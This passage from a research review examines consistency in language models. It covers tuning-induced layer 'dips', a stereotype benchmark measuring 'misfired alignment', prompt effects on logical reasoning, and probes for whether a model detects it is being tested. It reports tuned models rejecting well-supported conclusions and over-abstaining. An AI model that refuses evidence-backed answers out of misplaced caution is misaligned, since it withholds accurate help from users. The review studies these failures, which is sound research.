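Base models already have the dip, so instruction tuning did not create it. Tuning amplified the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters and reduced it slightly in Llama 3. There was also little inconsistency for tuning to hide here, since the base models already scored at least 97%. Part of the increase in Qwen2.5 might have occurred because tuning widened every gap between scores, which would enlarge the dip even if the path from layer to layer kept its shape. Dividing each dip by the final DiD would show whether this happened.

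A small training experiment fits the definition of hiding better. Deng fine-tuned three base models and tested them on items with new verbs and sentence patterns. One method, output-only tuning, rewarded correct answers. A second method also penalised the model whenever a layer between 30% and 85% of its depth favoured the wrong answer.

| Dip measured by transplant | Before training | Output-only tuning | With middle-layer penalty |
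|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Output-only tuning raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 96.5% to 100% and made its dip 2.8 times larger. It raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy from 96.7% to 100% and increased its dip by about two-thirds. In Llama, the dip shrank. With the penalty, the dip fell by 67–70% in both Qwen models and accuracy was at least 99.6%, so these models can answer correctly without a large dip.

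If the larger dip hid a weakness, stressing the model should expose it. Deng compressed the models by replacing some weight matrices with simpler approximations. With its late layers compressed, the 7B model scored 93.8% without extra training and 99.9% after output-only tuning. This is hard to reconcile with a hidden weakness, because if tuning had made the answers depend more on rescue by the late layers, compressing those layers should have hurt the tuned model more, but it hurt it less. Perhaps tuning had also widened the right answers' lead over the wrong ones.

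With the middle layers compressed, accuracy was 69.6% without training, 87.2% after output-only tuning and 94.3% with the penalty. Both kinds of training therefore made the model more robust to this compression, and the penalty's advantage over output-only tuning was significant in two of three runs.

There is good evidence that the last layers correct some answers. When Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of the layers from a 7B Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, so most answers were already right before those layers. But among the third of questions with the largest dips, 11% of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a separate set of questions, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

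The clearest case of hiding comes from a more artificial test, in which Deng trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B to reverse a preference. Both learned the reversal with 100% accuracy. In Qwen, the old preference remained strong in the middle layers, and the last layer that disagreed with the output moved from 52% to 64% of the model's depth. In Llama, that layer moved slightly earlier, from 44% to 41%. The training therefore seems to have added a late correction in Qwen but changed the middle layers in Llama.

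Late layers fix wrong answers here, but late attention made correct answers wrong in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The test material may explain the difference. Zhou's negated prompts contained a cue for the wrong answer, whereas Deng designed the pairs so that both candidate answers appear equally in both contexts, which removes most such cues.

### Rejecting a conclusion that the evidence supports

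The idea that tuning can create errors goes back at least to *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which linked instruction tuning to cognitive biases, including the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The most detailed recent case concerns stereotypes. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, describe "misfired alignment", in which a model rejects a well-supported negative conclusion about someone from a stereotyped group. (Their first author, Naihao Deng, is not the Deng of *Wrong Before Right*.)

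The VETO benchmark has 2,032 pairs of short passages. In one pair, the first passage describes a grandfather struggling with a taxi app, and the question is whether he was uncomfortable using the phone. The second passage swaps the roles, and the question is about the grandson. Both passages give equally strong evidence for the correct answer, "yes". A model misfires if it answers "no" about the grandfather and "yes" about the grandson.

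A misfire is a failure of invariance. The "no" conflicts with its own passage, but it does not contradict the other answer, which is about a different person in a different passage.

Deng and colleagues calculate two rates:

misfired alignment rate = pairs with only the stereotyped person's question wrong / pairs with the other person's question right

bias rate = pairs with only the other person's question wrong / pairs with the stereotyped person's question right

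Claude Opus 4.7, for example, answered both questions correctly in 1,491 pairs and neither in 308. It got only the stereotyped person's question wrong in 178 pairs and only the other person's wrong in 55. Its misfire rate is 178 / (1,491 + 178) = 10.7%, and its bias rate is 55 / (1,491 + 55) = 3.6%.

Across 25 tuned models, the misfire rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%. Seven human annotators had no misfires on the 71 pairs where the same person saw both passages, but with so few pairs, their true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

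#### Misfire or general instability?

A model that answers erratically will sometimes, by chance, get only the stereotyped person's question wrong. It should get only the other person's question wrong about equally often, so a study needs to compare the two rates.

| Model | Misfire rate (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
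| Gemma 3 27B | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.4-nano has the highest misfire rate, but it makes the reverse error even more often. In 11 of the 25 models, the bias rate is at least as high as the misfire rate. Deng and colleagues name seven models with significantly more misfires than reverse errors, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models. They name six with the opposite pattern. (Their results table marks nine models with significantly more misfires, and their appendix ten.) Random instability cannot easily explain the gap in GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the effect is probably real in some models. But all seven named models are tuned, and Deng and colleagues did not test their base versions, so we cannot conclude from these results alone that tuning created the effect.

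Some of the benchmark's "correct" answers are also debatable. One passage says that the poor side of a neighbourhood is "where all the drugs are", and the benchmark expects "yes" to "Do poor people use drugs?" A cautious reader might say that the passage doesn't establish this, whether it is about poor people or rich people.

#### Inside three models

Deng and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B. None of these three models is among the seven named in the main text, although the appendix adds Gemma. Llama makes misfires and reverse errors equally often, and Mistral makes more reverse errors than misfires, so the misfires in these two models may be largely ordinary mistakes.

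For each model, they selected 30 misfires and 30 control pairs in which both answers were right. All of these came from an experiment that put a sentence against stereotyping before the question. They then looked for a "handoff", in which the logit lens shows "yes" ahead by more than 1 point somewhere in the first half of the layers but "no" ahead by more than 1 point at the last layer.

To test whether particular attention heads cause the misfires, they disabled each head in turn and calculated

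specificity = change towards "yes" for the stereotyped person − change towards "yes" for the other person

They averaged this over the 30 misfires and then disabled the ten highest-scoring heads together.

| Model | Misfires with a handoff | Misfires corrected without the ten heads | Control answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 80% | 100% |
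| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 17% | 87% |

No control pair could have had a handoff, because a handoff requires a final "no" and the controls all end in "yes". A better comparison would use questions whose correct answer is "no". If the early layers favoured "yes" there too, the handoffs would reflect a general bias towards "yes" that later layers remove. Deng and colleagues had already written such questions to keep their human annotators attentive. These questions ask about the person to whom the evidence does not apply.

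Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would also improve the test of attention heads. Every correct answer in VETO is "yes", so disabling heads that favour "no" will correct misfires even if those heads have nothing to do with stereotypes. The specificity score reduces this problem, but the researchers used the same 30 misfires to choose the heads and to test them, which makes the results look better than they would on new pairs. They also report no test with random heads.

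The intervention worked worst in Gemma, the only one of the three models with evidence of excess misfires. Disabling ten attention heads corrected 5 of its 30 misfires but spoiled 4 of its 30 control answers.

#### Was the base model coherent?

The comparison with base models is the most direct test of whether tuning creates the fault.

| Model | Misfires, base | Misfires, instruct | Right about the other person, base | Right about the other person, instruct |
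|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 6.2% | 98.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.6% | 6.3% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3% | 5.7% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

Base Llama rarely misfires, which suggests that instruction tuning created the inconsistency, but the comparison cannot show whether the base model followed the evidence or merely favoured "yes". Its results are close to those of a model that answers "yes" to everything, which would score 100% on VETO and never misfire. Base Mistral answered "no" to 78.4% of questions about the other person, so Deng and colleagues treat its result as inconclusive.

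After tuning, Llama's most common error was to get both questions in a pair wrong. The published rates imply that this happened in about 28% of pairs, and that it got only the question about the stereotyped person wrong in about 4%. If tuning created a fault in this model, it was mainly a tendency not to confirm negative statements about anyone, stereotyped or not.

Gemma gives the fairest comparison because its base and instruct versions are about equally accurate. Its misfire rate rose by only 1.7 points, which is hard to interpret because the base and instruct models received different prompt layouts, and changing the output format alone can raise Llama's rate from 6.2% to 9.1%. Checking whether misfires rose more than reverse errors would also require the base models' bias rates.

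Deng and colleagues also found that the two questions' scores differed much more in the late layers of the instruct models than in those of the base models. However, they had selected pairs that the instruct models got wrong. Even if both versions got equally many pairs wrong, but different ones, the instruct model would show the larger difference on the pairs it got wrong. Repeating the analysis on pairs that the base model got wrong would make the comparison fair.

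### Amplified or new?

A fault that appears after tuning may have been present in a weaker form before it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports this pattern in the heads that carry a wrong answer from the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. The ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruct model, and the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model.

Laubrock's main experiment shows that tuning can make a model's answers worse even when the model holds the relevant information. Laubrock asked the six base models and their tuned versions whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Probes could separate the two kinds of text in every model, but with identical prompts, the tuned model's answers separated them less well than the base model's in 14 of 18 comparisons. On newspaper articles, for example, the base version of Qwen3 8B gave an AI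 text a higher "AI" score than a human text about 40% of the time, and the tuned version did so about 24% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The decline depended partly on the prompt's wording, and appeared with all three prompts that Laubrock tried in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

Laubrock then tested whether changing the training data could cause such an effect. He trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original tuning data, with and without 1,994 added examples that correctly labelled news texts as human or AI writing. The added examples, about 9% of the training data, improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where human texts now tended to get the higher "AI" score. The model had probably learned to rely on some features that mark AI writing in news but are more typical of human writing in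 chats.

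## Do system prompts make a model more consistent?

A system prompt such as "You are a careful logician" might make a model contradict itself less often, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this directly by counting the contradictions between a model's answers with and without a system prompt. The algebraic projection study varied its prompt, but it scored single facts. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change an instruction somewhere in the input, and from others that examine how such a change affects the model's internal states.

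### What a prompt can change

Suppose a model answers "yes" to both "Is this coin silver?" and "Is it not silver?", but answers both correctly when given a system prompt. The prompt may have changed the computation, so that the model now works out how "not" affects the answer. Or it may have changed only how the model expresses the answer. In that case, the model was already working this out without the prompt, but a tendency to say "yes" hid the result, and the prompt weakened that tendency.

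A system prompt can also change a probe's score without changing the model's information or answers. The prompt alters the states at later positions, so a probe fitted without it may score higher or lower.

A researcher could tell these effects apart by asking the model the same questions and their negations with the system prompt, with neutral text of the same length, and with no added text. The table shows the results expected if the prompt had only one of these effects.

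| What the prompt changes | Model's answers | Probe fitted without the prompt | Probe refitted with the prompt | Prompted middle-layer state copied into an unprompted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computation | change | may change | changes | moves the answer |
| Only the expression | change | stays the same | stays the same | does not move the answer |
| Only what the probe picks up | stay the same | changes | stays the same | does not move the answer |

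Real prompts will often have several effects at once, so the copied state may carry a habit, such as a preference for "no", along with the logic. Copying it into runs on both the question and its negation would help separate the two, because a habit shifts both answers in the same direction.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, did this kind of swap on other tasks, in three language models and three models that also take images. In one task, a model read a story after the question "What topic is this text about?" and again after a question about the emotion the story expresses. They replaced the topic run's state at the last input position, at one layer, with the state from the emotion run, and checked whether the model now named the emotion.

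They also tried to predict the emotion state from the topic state with a single formula for all stories, fitted on some and tested on others. Three of the formulas, in order of flexibility, were:

shift: x + b

shift, rotation and uniform scaling: b + c(x − a)Q

affine map: b + (x − a)M

Here x is the topic state, a and b are fitted vectors, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, and M is any matrix. The two simpler formulas accounted for much of the change between prompts. Neither alters the relative distances between stories, so both preserve the information about how the stories differ.

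Even a shift can make a fixed probe fail, though. Suppose a probe scores true statements +1 and false ones −1, with a cut-off at 0. If a prompt adds 3 to every score, the probe will classify all the statements as true, although a new cut-off at +3 would separate them perfectly. The risk is greatest near the output, because the difference between prompts grew with depth. On Cheng and Kriegeskorte's measure, it was at most about 0.01 in the early layers and between 0.1 and 1 at the top.

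Only the affine map and the more complex formulas predicted states that nearly reproduced how the stories were arranged under the target prompt, and the model's answers improved too. The prompts had therefore also reorganised the information. But these prompts contained different questions, which call for different computations. A system prompt that leaves the question unchanged might have much less effect.

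### An instruction to think step by step

Gu and Chen's controlled reformulation benchmark measures consistency in answers and compares two prompts. It has 350 families of five questions, 50 families in each of seven categories. Each family contains a base question and four reformulations, such as a double negation or a contrapositive ("if P then Q" becomes "if not Q then not P"). One of the four normally reverses the answer, and the others preserve it. The main score, family consistency, is the share of families in which the model answers all five questions correctly.

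GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but had a family consistency of only 60.3%. Little of this gap arises because five questions offer more chances for error than one. If the reformulations had been as easy as the base questions and errors had been independent, the score would have been about 95%. GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives, at 72.4%, compared with 98.7% for a change to the passive voice. Unlike GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive voice (94.3%) than on contrapositives (95.9%).

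Both prompts open with "You are a logical reasoning assistant." One then asks for exactly one of "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The other tells the model to think step by step about the logical structure before giving one of the same answers. Gu and Chen do not say whether they sent these texts as system prompts or as part of the user's message. They tested no prompt without the opening sentence, so the comparison tests the instruction to think step by step, not the effect of a role or a system prompt.

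That instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% (211 families) to 61.7% (216). GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, with and without its built-in reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Gu and Chen conclude that the inconsistency reflects the models' capabilities rather than the prompting technique. Two prompts are too few to support such a general conclusion, especially as neither mentions contradiction. Even a prompt that mentioned it might not help much if the model sees each question in a separate conversation, because it could not compare its answers.

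An unchanged total can also hide large changes. This happened when Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, which is a setting rather than a prompt, from none to high.

| Family consistency of GPT-5.4 (%) | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
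| Multi-step inference | 100 | 100 |
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| All families | 86.6 | 86.6 |

The instruction to think step by step could also have had offsetting effects, but Gu and Chen do not report its results by category. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's total from 60.3% to 85.4%, far more than the instruction did.

The low score on nested negation may partly reflect how the model reads the question. One item asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" If the question is taken literally, the two negations cancel and the answer is "yes". But English speakers also use "Is it not the case that …?" to ask for confirmation. On that reading, the question is whether cats are not mammals, and the answer is "no". A model could therefore know the facts and still fail this family of questions. A prompt explaining how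 to read them might raise the score without improving the model's logic.

On quantifiers, reasoning made GPT-5.4 too cautious. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, compared with 5 without reasoning, and the benchmark counts all these answers as wrong. The published counts imply that only 5 of the 119 were on contrapositives. In at least 35 of the 40 failed families, the model therefore answered the contrapositive correctly but abstained on another version, so it was inconsistent rather than uniformly cautious. Some of the abstentions may be defensible, since modern logic does not always allow the step from "all" to "some".

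### A warning against assumptions

One added sentence can make answers much worse. In the study of misfired alignment, Deng and colleagues put a warning at the start of the passage about the stereotyped person and left the matching passage about the other person unchanged. Each warning began "It is not okay to assume", and one concerned the idea that gay men have HIV or AIDS more often than others. The passage still described a gay man facing discrimination for being HIV positive, so the correct answer to "Is the gay man HIV positive?" was still "yes".

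The misfire rate rose in all 25 models, by 2.6 to 64.3 percentage points (median 28.6). Every increase was statistically significant.

| Model | Without warning (%) | With warning (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.8 | 76.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.9 | 62.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 41.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.3 | 35.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 17.4 |
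| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.6 | 21.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 2.6 |

Larger versions of the same model were usually less affected. In the GPT-5.4 family, for example, the increase was 43.3 points for nano, 23.8 for mini and 17.4 for the full model.

The experiment put the warning in the user's message. The system prompt stayed the same and only set a helpful role and the output format. The same warning might have more or less effect in a system prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

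Deng and colleagues argue that the added sentence caused the increase, because nothing else changed. That is right for the sentence as a whole, but they attribute the effect to the norm it expresses, and they report no test with a neutral sentence of the same length. Some of the increase might come from having extra text before the passage, or from the sentence's wording, which mentions the group and the trait that the question asks about, alongside the word "not".

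Three controls would help: a neutral sentence, a warning about an unrelated group, and a matching warning about the other person. If the warning about the other person also turned correct answers into "no", the fault would be a general reluctance to confirm whatever the prompt warns against, rather than special treatment of stereotyped groups. Neutral text alone is unlikely to explain an increase of 64 points, so the meaning of the warning probably matters in the most affected models.

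Reasoning had mixed effects on the misfire rate. Instructing the models to think step by step raised it from 11.8% to 22.3% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 6.2% to 13.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Built-in reasoning lowered it from 17.6% to 12.3% in GPT-5.4 and from 10.7% to 8.6% in Claude Opus 4.7. The small and large models reasoned by different methods, so size may not explain the difference.

Five worked examples lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 17.6% to 13.7%. The correct answer to every example and every test question was "yes", so the examples may have taught the model to say "yes" more readily. That would change how the model expresses its answers but not how it uses evidence.

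### Comparing layers with and without a prompt

Testing whether a prompt stabilises the last layers requires comparing layer-wise scores with and without it. This is difficult because a prompt can also change where in the model the truth becomes readable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the instruction "Is the following correct?" had this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and also changed the direction of truth probes. For sums with one or two operations, probes fitted without the instruction improved abruptly at a particular layer, while probes fitted with it improved gradually and were at their best only in the final layers. For simple facts, including negated ones, both kinds of probe were almost perfect by the middle layers.

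It would therefore be wrong to conclude from a comparison at a middle layer that the instruction harms arithmetic, or from a comparison of the middle with the end that it protects the last layers. The instruction also changes where the probe reads the model's state, from the end of the statement to just after "Answer:", where the model is about to give its verdict. The researchers used two control prompts to check that extra words alone did not cause the differences.

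Probes fitted without the instruction also did worse on states produced with it, especially for arithmetic. But probes fitted under differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions. For truth, the presence of an instruction therefore mattered more than its wording.

Wording matters much more in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which studies a different concept, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six texts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, put them before identical tasks, and formed all 36 pairs of one text from each set. For each pair, Noël subtracted the model's average state under one text from its average state under the other to get a direction, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity.

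Directions calculated from the same pair of texts, using separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated test questions from ordinary requests at its best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the score rose with model size for 21 pairs of texts and fell for 15. Changing only the text about ordinary use could move the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

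Differences between the models themselves accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. To work out what would make a comparison between models reliable, Noël used

reliability = V / (V + P/k + T/n + R/(kn))

V is the variance between models, P reflects how differently the models respond to different prompts, T reflects how differently they respond to different test items, and R is the remainder. The number of prompts is k, and the number of sets of test items is n. With one prompt and one set of test items, reliability was 0.018, far below the usual standard of 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

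Moving a prompt between the system role and the user's message can matter too. Noël compared another group's published scores for the same four models with a baseline, the scores the method produces when the labels are scrambled. One model clearly beat the baseline only when the prompt was in the system role, and two others did only when it was in the user's message.

These results apply less directly to logic than the ones on truth probes. Noël's texts define the concept the direction is meant to capture, so changing the text can change the concept. In a logic experiment, the system prompt is the same for valid and invalid arguments, so most of its effect should cancel out when the researcher fits a new probe. The reliability figures also come from only four models, and Noël found that the size of these figures did not carry over to two other model families, although prompts still mattered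 more than test items. Still, a logic study with a single prompt, such as Miyashita's structured prompt or the shorter Spark Prompt, cannot show how much of its result depends on that wording.
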